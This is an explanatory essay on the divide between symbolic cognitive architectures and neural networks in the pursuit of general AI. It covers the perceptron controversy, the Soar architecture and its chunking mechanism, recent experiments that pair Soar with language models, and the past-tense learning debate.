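# Symbolic cognitive architectures and deep learning in the search for general AI: the divide and the attempts to join them

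## Cognitive architectures, neural networks and the idea of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do the broad range of mental tasks that people can do. Researchers have pursued it through both symbolic AI and deep learning. Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols and works on them with stated rules. Its largest systems are cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs for a whole mind, with memories, a decision cycle and learning mechanisms. Knowledge of particular tasks is then added by people or learned from experience. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units, usually on large amounts of data. The networks store what they learn in the strengths of the connections. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. Hybrid systems, also called neuro-symbolic, combine neural networks with symbolic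 parts.

The split between symbolic and neural-network approaches dates from the 1950s and 1960s. It concerns both a theory of mind and a practical choice about how much of a mind people should write down and how much a machine should learn.

### Symbols, rules and architectures

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University set out the symbolic side's founding claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis, in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in March 1976. A symbol, in their sense, is a physical pattern, such as a string of bits in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, which the system's processes create, change, copy and destroy. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate processes that the system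 can carry out, so it can hold its own procedures as data and run them.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. "Necessary" is the stronger claim, and means that anything generally intelligent, including a human being, will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. They used "general intelligence" to mean the same scope of action that people have.

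They presented this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. They based the case for sufficiency on twenty years of programs that played chess, solved puzzles and handled some language. They based the case for necessity on psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud over problems and wrote programs to reproduce the steps. They also cited the absence of any specific competing hypothesis. In that part of the argument they considered behaviourism and Gestalt psychology as rivals, but did not discuss neural networks.

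Newell and Simon meant their hypothesis as a claim about how an intelligent machine is itself organised, and they ruled out the weaker reading that a universal computer could imitate such a machine. A neural network therefore does not support the hypothesis merely because it runs on a digital computer, which manipulates symbols. A simulated network whose knowledge lies in millions of numbers, with no expressions that designate anything, would be a counterexample if it were generally intelligent.

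A second hypothesis in the lecture is that symbol systems solve problems by searching. They generate candidate structures and test them, using heuristics (rough guides) to try the promising ones early. A chess player, for example, can test for checkmate but has no procedure that simply produces winning moves, so the player must generate moves and judge them by fallible measures.

The commonest way to write knowledge into such a system is the production rule, an instruction of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The rule fires when its conditions match working memory, the store of what the system is currently attending to. Suppose a household robot's working memory holds three items: the goal is to be in the kitchen, the robot is in the hall, and the door between hall and kitchen is closed. One rule might be:

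*If the goal is to be in room X, and the robot is in room Y, and the door between Y and X is closed, then open that door.*

The match assigns the kitchen to X and the hall to Y. When the robot opens the door, working memory changes, and a different rule now matches, which moves the robot through open doors. Because X and Y are variables, the same rule works for every pair of rooms. But somebody has to write the rules, and for a large subject this is so slow and expensive that researchers call the problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

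A set of rules does not determine which rule fires when several match at once, or where new rules come from. A cognitive architecture settles such questions once, for all tasks. In *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, Langley (2017) compares it to the architecture of a building, which fixes the floors, rooms and doors but not the furniture or the people. The fixed parts of a cognitive architecture are its memory stores, the format of their contents and a repeating cycle. In each cycle, the system matches its long-term rules against working memory, selects among those that match (a step called conflict resolution) and carries out the chosen actions. Many architectures also have a mechanism that builds new rules from experience.

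Langley acknowledges that this design has a weakness, which is that traditional architectures apply a rule only when all of its conditions match. In one example, a man who wants a raise tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. A human reader immediately recognizes blackmail, but a rule that needs the unstated facts in working memory will not fire.

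### Units, weights and training

A neural network is built from much smaller parts. The simplest kind of unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrated this with a seesaw in *Perceptrons* (1969). Seven points along the plank are numbered 1 to 7, with the pivot at 4, and any of them may hold a pebble. Each point *i* has the weight *i* − 4, and the threshold is zero. With pebbles on points 2 and 7, the sum is −2 + 3 = 1, so the unit outputs 1, meaning that the plank tips to the right. With pebbles on 1 and 6, the sum is −3 + 2 = −1, so the unit outputs 0.

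Someone who understood levers chose those weights, but a learning procedure can find usable ones from examples alone. In a version with only points 2 and 6, both weights start at 0. When the unit wrongly gives 0, the procedure adds 1 to the weight of every point that holds a pebble, and when the unit wrongly gives 1, it subtracts 1 from the weight of every such point.

- A pebble on 6 should tip the seesaw right. The sum is 0, so the unit is wrong, and the weight of point 6 rises to 1.
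- Pebbles on 2 and 6 balance, so the output should be 0. The sum is 1, which is wrong, and the weights fall to −1 and 0.
- The lone pebble on 6 comes round again. The sum is 0, wrong once more, and its weight returns to 1.

The weights are now −1 and 1, and the unit gives the correct answer for every arrangement of those two pebbles. People wrote the learning rule and supplied the examples, but nobody programmed the law of the lever into the unit.

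Deep networks stack many layers of units, which makes it hard to tell how much a weight three layers back should change when the final output is wrong. Backpropagation calculates this with the chain rule of calculus. The units give graded outputs instead of a sharp 0 or 1, so that a small change in any weight produces a small, calculable change in the error.

A network with two weights in a row is enough to show how backpropagation works. An input of 1 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 and then by a weight of 2, so the output is 1. Suppose the right answer was 2. If the error is half the squared difference, it is 0.5, and its slope with respect to the output is 1 − 2 = −1. The second weight's input was 0.5, so its slope is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The first weight's input was 1, and its effect on the output is multiplied by the second weight, so its slope is −1 × 2 × 1 = −2. Subtracting a tenth of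 each slope from its weight changes the first weight to 0.7 and the second to 2.05, which raises the output to 1.435, closer to 2. Real networks apply a nonlinear function at each unit and can have billions of weights, but their slopes are calculated in the same way.

A language model is a large network trained in this way to predict text. Its input is text cut into words and pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every piece that might come next. During training on an enormous amount of writing, the program compares those probabilities with the piece that followed and adjusts the weights by backpropagation. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and to work through problems in steps. To produce text, a program picks a likely piece, adds it to the input and runs the network again.

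### The perceptron controversy

In the early 1960s, researchers who worked on symbols and those who worked on networks still went to the same conferences. Newell later described the period as one large and rather chaotic scientific happening that ended around 1965.

The best-known network of the time was the perceptron of Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University. Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) describes the hardware version, the Mark I. A 20-by-20 grid of photocells detected projected letters and shapes. Wires in a deliberately near-random pattern connected the photocells to 512 "association units", and more wires connected these to eight output units. Electric motors adjusted the weights by turning dials. People set the wiring and the learning procedure, and the machine learned only the weights of the final layer of connections.

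Minsky and Papert's book was a mathematical study of what perceptrons can compute. One of its theorems shows that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each of its partial tests covers only a small patch of the picture. The proof uses four drawings. The first shows a long figure in two pieces. The second alters the figure's left end and the third alters its right end, and either change joins the pieces. The fourth makes both changes, which leaves the figure in two pieces again. If the perceptron classifies the first three drawings correctly, each single change must raise its sum above the threshold. No patch covers both ends, so making both changes raises the sum by both amounts. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the fourth drawing as connected.

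A similar argument applies to the more famous example, "exclusive or", where a unit should give 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit should give 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight alone must exceed the threshold. But then their sum exceeds it too, and the unit wrongly gives 1 when both inputs are on. An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit gives 1 when the first is on and the second is off.

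The prospects of neural networks therefore depended on those with more than one layer. Minsky and Papert's book had no comparable theorem about these, only the opinion that they would prove sterile. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls that opinion the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The full passage, which the website Quotewise reprints, is more guarded. Minsky and Papert called their view an "intuitive judgment" and thought it important for researchers to explain or overturn it.

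A guess about layered networks came to be treated as a proof against all networks. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own way of allocating resources and its own authorities. On this account, the proofs could be interpreted in several ways, and the interpretation that became official suited the approach that was already winning. When networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the history again.

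The interviews and documents in Olazaran's earlier doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), support that argument. They show that the funding had gone before the book came out. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up networks when its funding ended in 1966. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the US Office of Naval Research, recalled that the office could offer 40,000 to 50,000 dollars, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt never obtained a grant of that kind. His colleague David Block answered the book in a 1970 review, objecting that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a temporary step for the finished work. Few people noticed the review, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

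Olazaran goes further and maintains that nothing "logical" led from the theorems to the abandonment of networks. The theorems did not imply that networks should be abandoned, but this account probably gives too little weight to engineering. Nobody in the field then had a practical way to train several layers, as the thesis acknowledges. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy, thought a bigger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. The book seems to have confirmed a decline that was well under way. It also helped the winning side, and Olazaran reads Newell and Simon's remark about the lack of competing hypotheses as a product of this closed controversy.

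In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, the missing training method, could train networks with inner layers. Neural networks returned to the centre of AI in the late 1980s, and far more completely after a deep network won an image-recognition contest in 2012.

### A blurred boundary

Builders of cognitive architectures separated symbols from networks much less sharply than this quarrel suggests. The broadest count, *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016), estimated that about three hundred architectures existed and examined 84 that had a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. Of these, 49 were still active.

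They sorted the 84 architectures into symbolic, emergent and hybrid. In emergent architectures, behaviour arises from networks of simple units that need training. Hybrids were the largest group, and emergent architectures remained relatively few. New symbolic designs clustered between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, whereas most architectures begun after 2000 were hybrid.

Developers labelled only 34 of the architectures themselves, and earlier surveys disagreed over how to classify even Soar and ACT-R, the two best known. Langley's history helps explain the disagreement. The first rule-based architectures of the 1970s contained almost no numbers. By 1982 an ancestor of ACT-R attached strengths to its rules and activation levels to the items in memory, and Soar later added numerical scores.

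This is good evidence against a clean split, but weaker evidence that anyone had joined architectures to deep learning. A rule with a number attached counts towards "hybrid" even though it is not a neural network. Kotseruba and Tsotsos were surprised at how few architectures used deep learning, even for vision. They also left the work of companies such as DeepMind out of the survey because they thought it did not yet amount to a unified model of intelligence. That was a fair description in 2016, before large language models, and they expected deep learning to play some part in later architectures.

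### Three ways of joining

"Hybrid" covers too much to be useful without asking which part calls on which.

A symbolic system can have a hand-written control loop that runs a trained neural network when needed, most often for perception. The robot architecture DIARC, one of the 84 in the survey, uses a neural network to detect faces and laser readings to detect legs. This design is weakest where the network passes its output to the rules. If the network mislabels a camera image, the system applies its rules correctly to a false fact.

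Control can also run the other way, with a network calling symbolic tools. A language model given a long multiplication can write it as a line of code, which an ordinary program then executes, returning the result as text. The model's tendency to use this human-written program comes from training. The program calculates exactly, but its result can still be wrong for the original problem if the model wrote the wrong calculation.

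A network can also carry out symbol processing itself, without a separate symbolic part. Through training, its weights come to encode a procedure that handles variables and structure much as written rules do. Researchers have to establish this by testing the network on unfamiliar combinations or by examining its internal workings. If symbol processing is necessary for general intelligence, as Newell and Simon hypothesized, any generally intelligent network must work this way.

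One system can combine these arrangements. For example, a hand-written program may run a language model in a loop, and the model may call a calculator. The computer scientist Henry Kautz drew finer distinctions in his 2020 lecture *The Third AI Summer*, sorting neuro-symbolic systems into six types.

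## Soar: a hand-built architecture and its use of language models

Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest cognitive architectures still in wide use. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar in 1983, and Laird has developed it ever since. It combines both hypotheses from Newell and Simon's lecture in one program. It stores its knowledge in symbol structures and treats every task as a search through a problem space, which is a set of states and the operators that lead between them. Soar contains no neural network. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that its design rests on the assumption that the mind has enough regularities above the level of neurons to capture how it functions.

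People wrote the Soar architecture in C and C++, and every Soar agent runs on the same code. Agents differ only in their knowledge, part of which people write in Soar's own notation.

### One decision, step by step

In the earlier example of the household robot, a production rule was itself an action, so the robot opened the door once the rule matched. In Soar, all the rules that match fire at once, and Soar chooses between operators, such as opening a door or adding two numbers. Separate rules propose an operator, compare it with the alternatives and carry it out, so a programmer can add a reason for or against an action without rewriting the rule that performs it.

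Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, illustrate the cycle with a puzzle about water jugs. An agent has an unmarked 5-litre jug, an unmarked 3-litre jug and a river to fill them from, and must measure out exactly 1 litre. Suppose the agent has filled the small jug, poured it into the large one and filled the small one again. Each jug now holds 3 litres, and one more move will solve the puzzle.

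The cycle starts with an input phase, which puts the state of the jugs into working memory. In the elaboration phase, rules fire in waves until no more of them match. Three of these rules might be:

- *If a jug is not full, propose filling it.*
- *If a jug is not empty, propose emptying it.*
- *If jug A is not empty and jug B is not full, propose pouring A into B until A is empty or B is full.*

Here the rules propose four operators: fill the large jug, empty the large jug, empty the small jug, and pour the small jug into the large one. Other rules could add preferences, which are statements that one operator is better than another, the best available, or ruled out. If nobody has written such rules for this puzzle, Soar's fixed decision procedure finds four acceptable operators and no way to rank them, so it cannot choose and reaches what is called an impasse.

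To break the tie, Soar creates a substate (called a subgoal in early papers), a separate workspace where it runs the same decision cycle. Given suitable rules, the agent copies the jugs into the substate and tries the operators on the copy. Filling the large jug gives 5 and 3 litres, which does not help. Pouring the small jug into the large one works, because the large jug has room for only 2 litres and 1 litre stays behind. A rule compares this result with the target and marks the pour as best, which resolves the tie. Soar discards the substate and selects the pour, and application rules change the contents to 5 litres and 1 litre. In a robot, the output phase would then send commands to the arm.

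If no single move had reached the target, the agent would have met another tie inside the substate and opened another substate below it. Soar can therefore plan several moves ahead without a separate planning module. It also opens a substate when no rule proposes an operator, or when it selects an operator that no rule can carry out directly. For example, a robot might select "fetch" and then work out in a substate that it has to find the object, go to it and pick it up.

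### Chunking

When a substate produces a result, Soar automatically builds a new rule from it, called a chunk. It traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects whatever they tested in the original state. Those facts become the conditions of the chunk, and the result becomes its action. For the jugs, a chunk might read:

*If the target is 1 litre, and a proposed operator would pour jug A into jug B, and A holds 3 litres, and B holds 3 litres and has a capacity of 5, then that operator is best.*

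The next time this situation arises, the chunk fires during elaboration and there is no impasse. Its conditions leave out A's capacity, because the outcome of a pour depends only on how much A holds and how much room B has. The chunk would also fire, for example, if A were a 7-litre jug holding 3 litres. The quantities in its conditions are fixed, because the agent did its arithmetic on those particular numbers.

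How widely a chunk applies depends on how people describe the task. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom discuss this in *Soar: An Architecture for General Intelligence*, using the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. Their description treats the tiles and the cells of the frame as permanent objects, and a third kind of object records which tile is in which cell. A move changes only these records. They argue that learning is most general when independent aspects of a situation are represented independently. In early work on puzzles like this and tic-tac-toe, Soar learned rules that carried over between symmetrical positions, although nobody had described the symmetry to it.

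*Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) collected measurements from larger tasks. R1-Soar reproduced about a quarter of R1, an expert system that configured VAX computers. Within a single run, chunking reduced the effort by a factor of 3.6 when the system started with no hand-written rules for choosing between operators, and by a factor of 1.7 when it started with a full set. When R1-Soar ran the same task again, its solution was 20 to 200 times shorter. Little of the learning carried over to different tasks. Cypress-Soar, which designed sorting algorithms, needed 90 to 97% fewer decision cycles to design the same algorithm again, but at most 20% fewer to design a different one.

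The savings are large, but they come mostly from problems that Soar could already solve. Chunking compiles conclusions that an agent's existing rules allow, so a chunk inherits any errors in the reasoning that produced it. If the rule for simulating a pour were wrong, the chunk would store the mistake permanently.

*The Anatomy of a General Learning Mechanism* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented chunking as a general way to acquire rules from experience with goals. By 1987 the group had adopted the hypothesis that chunking was sufficient for all learning, though Steier and colleagues conceded that they had not definitively tested it. They also reported doubts about whether chunking could acquire new facts, and had begun experiments in which Soar learned to recognise and recall unfamiliar objects.

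### Later additions

Soar's developers went on to add other ways of learning and remembering, which in effect gave up the idea that chunking was enough.

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's choices according to reward. In Soar, some rules give an operator a number for its expected future reward, and Soar updates that number after the operator runs. In the standard calculation, Soar adds a fraction of the error to the old value. The error is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next operator, minus the old value. With an old value of 2, no immediate reward, a next operator worth 5, a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new value is 2 + 0.1 × (0 + 4.5 − 2) = 2.25. Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences fail to settle a choice, so a programmer can forbid collisions outright and let a robot learn the best approach speed from experience. Chunking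 does not operate where these numbers decide the outcome, because it requires reasoning that always gives the same result.

Semantic memory stores facts as graphs of linked symbols. A rule retrieves a fact by giving a partial description, such as a room with a trash can. When several facts fit, Soar favours those the agent has used recently or often, and those linked to what is already in working memory. An agent that has been dealing with a river will therefore tend to retrieve the river sense of "bank". Episodic memory stores a snapshot of the agent's situation after every decision, so a robot can look up where it last saw an object.

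The spatial-visual system handles imagery. In Laird's example, an agent pictures the word "WOW", turns the picture upside down and recognises "MOM". An agent can also use the system to simulate a vehicle's path and check for collisions, or to keep track of a block that the robot's arm has hidden from the camera. The system passes symbolic descriptions to working memory, such as that one object is to the left of another, but not the underlying geometry.

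### Who writes the rules

The largest Soar systems are still the simulated pilots of the 1990s. TacAir-Soar, built between 1992 and 1997, has more than 8,000 rules. With its helicopter counterpart, RWA-Soar, it flew all of the US military's tactical air missions in large training simulations. The pilots could change missions and command structure in flight, and they communicated in standard military language. Other Soar agents have controlled more than 20 kinds of real robot, and some have run without interruption for 30 days.

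According to Laird, Soar's long-term memories have held millions of items while it still made decisions within about 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time behaviour. The difficulty is getting knowledge into those memories. In 1987 the standard way to give Soar a new task was for a "Soarware engineer" to analyse the task and write all its rules. This is an example of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The engineer has to understand both the subject and the architecture, state things that an expert would never think to mention, and write new rules for each task.

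Steier and colleagues described an early way around the problem. Soar read a task description in simplified English, followed it step by step and turned the steps into chunks. The chunks were nearly identical to the rules a programmer would have written. The method worked for the eight-puzzle and for missionaries and cannibals, a river-crossing puzzle.

Rosie, a Soar agent begun in 2011, took this much further. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles from a human instructor, including their goals, legal moves and special terms such as "captured". It has also learned to make deliveries using a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol a building and raise the alarm if there is a fire.

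Soar's defenders usually point to how it learns, and Rosie is also their best evidence. A Soar agent can learn a task from a single lesson. It learns while it works, adds new rules without overwriting old ones, and stores them in a form people can read. In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, Laird, Wray and colleagues contrast this with language models, which developers train in advance. A prompt changes a model's behaviour only temporarily, and repeated retraining can erase what the model learned earlier.

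The defence is fair but leaves out a great deal. A single lesson is enough for Rosie because people have already supplied its language rules, its knowledge of actions and its ability to plan. Laird also notes that agents do not learn new tasks from scratch without such knowledge. Rosie understands only restricted language, cannot form new abstract concepts and needs close human guidance to make much progress.

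Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities that a general agent should have. He marked eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no", one of which was common sense. He wrote that after 40 years of work on Soar, it still felt as though essential elements were missing.

### A language model in the teacher's place

Language models contain much everyday knowledge that nobody wrote down for Soar, such as where people keep their mugs. Laird's group first used one in a simulated office robot. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) combined the model's answers with human instruction and the robot's own exploration, but people still had to correct many of the model's answers.

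The same group then had the agent do most of the correcting. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) uses a Soar agent that learns from instruction in the same way as Rosie. The agent previously asked a person to describe the goal for each object, for example that a can should end up in the recycling bin. The new version gets that description from a language model. As before, the agent then plans how to reach the goal, and chunking turns the plan into rules.

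Kirk and colleagues call their method STARS. It has three steps:

- **Search.** The agent prompts GPT-3 for a goal and collects many likely answers instead of one.
- **Analysis and repair.** It then simulates using each answer. Its own parser has to understand the sentence, each object mentioned has to be in view, and the robot has to be able to grasp whatever needs moving. When an answer fails, the agent sends it back with the reason, such as "Cannot see a cabinet", and collects a new set.
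- **Selection.** GPT-4 receives the surviving answers as a numbered list and picks the most reasonable.

A person can also oversee the process by answering yes or no to the chosen goal. In the baseline, the agent used a carefully designed prompt containing examples and took the answer to which GPT-3 gave the highest average probability.

In the tests, a one-armed robot in a simulated kitchen and office had to put away 35 kitchen objects, 15 groceries and 12 things from a desk. The percentages are the share of required outcomes it achieved, including closing any doors it had opened.

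| Method | Tidy kitchen | Store groceries | Organise office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples (baseline) | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Search only | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search and selection | 40.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Search, analysis and repair | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| All three steps (STARS) | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| STARS with human oversight | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Collecting more answers did not help by itself, and neither did having GPT-4 choose among unchecked answers. Results began to improve when the agent checked the answers against its own situation to reject unusable ones. More than 70% of the answers for the kitchen were unusable, as were 58% of those for the groceries and 85% of those for the office.

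The kitchen score was lower because the scoring treated dishes on the table as dirty, but the agent could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one. When Kirk and colleagues added to the GPT-4 prompt that dishes on the table were dirty, along with similar facts, the score rose to 92.5%.

With oversight, the baseline also reached 100%, but the user had to supply 403 words of instruction for the kitchen. STARS needed only 127, many of them a plain "yes" or "no", though it used more than three times as much language-model text as the baseline. Soar's clearest contribution to the experiment was chunking, which stored what the agent learned, so the agent completed every task without consulting the language model when the user gave the same order again.

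The tests were small. The office percentages look like fractions of 14 outcomes, so the rise from 35.7% to 92.9% would mean eight more things in the right place. Kirk and colleagues ran STARS ten times and got almost the same results each time, so chance probably doesn't explain the improvement, although they ran the other methods only once.

A more serious gap is that Kirk and colleagues did not compare STARS with any competing system. They left out robots that rely more heavily on language models, on the grounds that those learn sequences of actions and not goals. The experiment therefore shows that a Soar agent does better when it checks a model's answers, but not that the checking requires Soar, since an ordinary program could also look up whether a cabinet is in view. Some of the answers failed only because the agent's hand-built parser did not know a word, which is a weakness on the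 symbolic side of the hybrid. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, so the share of unusable answers is a poor guide to what a current model would produce.

In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) agree that the language of instructable agents is very limited and would not work well with people who have not learned its limits. They propose using a language model to translate everyday speech into forms that a Soar agent can process, while the agent keeps control of the robot and checks the translations against its own knowledge. Their example is a private chef robot that has to work out which knife "the knife" refers to. They tested parts of the idea with ChatGPT, but their research group had so far done little to connect a language model to the agent.

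### Language models that write Soar's rules

Kirk and colleagues' agent needed only goals from the language model, because people had already described the actions and objects. The model had a larger role in *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024). It translated a plain-language description of a type of problem into a semi-formal specification, a task a person would normally do. An existing reasoning system could then use the specification to solve examples of the problem.

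Yuan and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, went further and had language models write executable Soar rules. A generator model receives the problem in plain language, extracts from Soar's documentation and the best set of rules so far. Soar runs the rules it writes. A critic model then reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the generator revises the rules. People supplied the documentation, the prompts and a simple set of working rules to start from.

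The test consisted of 100 water-jug problems, 20 of which had three jugs. Even the shortest solutions to the hard problems took more than ten steps. Yuan and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it took more than 500,000 decision cycles.

| Source of the rules | Easy | Medium | Hard | Three jugs | Average cycles when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-written rules | 100% | 100% | 46.7% | 100% | 27,019 |
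| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 76% | 76% | 20% | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 84% | 72% | 46.7% | 85% | 20,670 |
| Full system with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 92% | 76.7% | 80% | 14 |
| Full system with Qwen-Max | 96% | 92% | 86.7% | 90% | 16 |

The full system solved 86% of the problems with Gemini and 91% with Qwen, compared with 84% for the hand-written rules. Without an example to copy, neither model produced a working set of rules. Removing the critic lowered the Qwen system's success rate by 23 percentage points and raised the number of cycles back into the thousands, so feedback from running the rules seems essential.

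The drop from about 27,000 cycles to about 15 is much less impressive than it looks. Yuan and colleagues describe the hand-written rules as basic and unoptimised, and the cycle counts suggest that these rules picked legal moves almost at random. The puzzles are also tiny. With a 7-litre and a 9-litre jug, every reachable state has at least one jug either full or empty, which allows only 32 states. A textbook search that never visits the same state twice would finish almost at once. The best rules that Gemini produced for this problem worked in much the same way, looking one move ahead and avoiding earlier states. Soar's documentation already covers look-ahead search and chunking for the water-jug problem, and the generator had access to that material. A Soar program written by an expert would have been a fairer baseline.

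The success rates also need careful interpretation, because the hand-written rules failed only on the hard problems, where the cycle limit stopped them, whereas the generated rules sometimes failed even on easy ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a good architecture can matter more than model size, because the smaller Gemini Flash outperformed Gemini Pro. But Flash had documentation and repeated feedback, while Pro had one example and one attempt. The experiment does show that a model can learn to write valid Soar rules if it can run them and see what happens. It is harder to say whether a model could overcome the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in a system like TacAir-Soar, which has 8,000 rules. No short description contains everything the pilot has to know, and no single number shows whether the rules are right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are vaguer and noisier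 than theirs.

In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried an even smaller task, asking ChatGPT to translate a counting program between Soar and ACT-R. Both architectures fit the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of what such designs share, but their programs do not correspond line by line. ACT-R passes information through separate buffers, including ones for goals and retrieved memories, while Soar has one working memory and a cycle of operators. The researchers made six attempts in each direction and report initial syntax error rates of 67% going into Soar and 72% going into ACT-R. Every translation eventually ran, after two or three rounds on average, but even for a program this simple, experts had to diagnose the errors and tell ChatGPT what to fix.

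Work of this kind remains a small part of research on Soar. Of the 21 works from 2025 and 2026 on Soar's *Publications* page, four mention language models in their titles, and one of those is about design patterns that Soar researchers find in language agents. Most of the others cover subjects such as drones, formal verification and metacognition.

### A transformer as a memory

In all these experiments the language model stays outside Soar and learns nothing from the agent. In their 2023 proposal, Laird and colleagues suggest putting a network inside Soar. It would be a transformer, the type used in language models, but it would learn from the agent's own experience instead of human-written text. As working memory changed, the transformer would learn to predict the next changes, just as a language model learns to predict the next word. In *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language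 Models*, Joshi and Ustun (2024) discuss another way of combining the two technologies, with reference to Soar and to Sigma, an architecture that Rosenbloom developed later.

The transformer would become another long-term memory. A rule could send it a specific query, or the transformer could respond to everything in working memory without a query. Its predictions would go into a separate buffer, so that Soar's rules could treat them differently from other information and control whether the agent acts on them. The agent could use the predictions to detect unusual events or foresee the effects of an action.

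A transformer is attractive because it can generalise from similar cases, while Soar's rules need an exact match. Laird and colleagues would keep episodic memory beside it, because the two serve different purposes. For example, an agent needs a record of the promises it has made to someone, and a transformer could only predict the sort of promise the agent would be likely to make. The transformer would also lack one of the advantages claimed for chunking, because nobody could read what it had learned as a set of rules.

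Laird and colleagues did not build the system, and they name several obstacles:

- **Format.** Transformers normally take a sequence of items, while working memory is a graph in which many things change at once. The designers would have to flatten the graph into a sequence or use a type of transformer made for graphs, and existing ones seem to train on graphs that stay fixed.
- **Continuous training.** Developers usually train transformers on large, fixed collections of data. Training on one experience after another may never settle down, or may cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old.
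- **Too little experience.** Language models improve with vast amounts of data, and their training repeats the same data many times. A robot lives through each event once.
- **Knowing how to use it.** The agent would need rules for turning predictions into plans, and it is unclear whether people can write general ones that work for every task.

They worry less about speed. Soar's inner loop takes under a millisecond, but the architecture can keep running while it waits for a slower memory, and a transformer trained on one agent's lifetime of experience would be far smaller than a language model. The transformer would still have to keep up with events around the robot.

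If continuous training proves impractical, the transformer could instead be trained during a form of sleep. A robot might work for eight hours, relying on chunking and its other memories to learn new things. While inactive, it would replay the day from episodic memory to train the transformer further, and during longer breaks it could retrain the network completely. Laird and colleagues suggest starting with this version, which could use existing training methods. Whether it would be practical depends on how many hours of training each hour of activity required.

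## The 1980s dispute over whether networks can follow rules

Soar's designers assumed that human behavior follows regular patterns because something like symbols and rules operates in the mind. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland offered another explanation and tested it on grammar, where the case for rules looked strongest. Their neural network learned to form the past tense of English verbs without being given a rule for it. The dispute that followed was mostly about human psychology, but its central question, whether a system that behaves as if it followed rules must contain them in some form, matters just as much for building AI.

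### The past-tense network

Children learn the English past tense in roughly three stages. At first they correctly use a few common past-tense verbs, most of them irregular. Then they start to say "goed" or "camed", and if an adult invents a verb such as "rick", they tend to form the past tense "ricked". Later the correct irregular forms return. Many linguists took the middle stage as evidence that the child had acquired a rule, since adults do not say "camed".

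In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland reproduced these stages with a network that had a single layer of adjustable weights. They trained it with Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure, not backpropagation.

People designed much of the system. It represents a word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds, so "came" consists of *start-k-a*, *k-a-m* and *a-m-end*. Each triple switches on units for combinations of phonetic features, such as a stop consonant followed by a vowel and then a nasal. The system has 460 input units for the verb and 460 output units for its past tense, and every input connects to every output, giving 211,600 weights. Training changes only these weights and the thresholds of the output units. A hand-built procedure converts the output features back into sounds.

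A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows where the three stages come from. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. One irregular pattern, 1-4-7, is unchanged. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on 2-5-8 and 1-4-7 alone, and it learned both fairly well as separate facts. Then they added the other 16 patterns, all regular. Training on 17 of the 18 patterns now shifted the weights towards swapping, so the network began to regularise 1-4-7, much as a child says "goed". Once it made few mistakes on the regular patterns, the remaining errors came mostly from the exception, and the weights slowly adjusted to fit that too.

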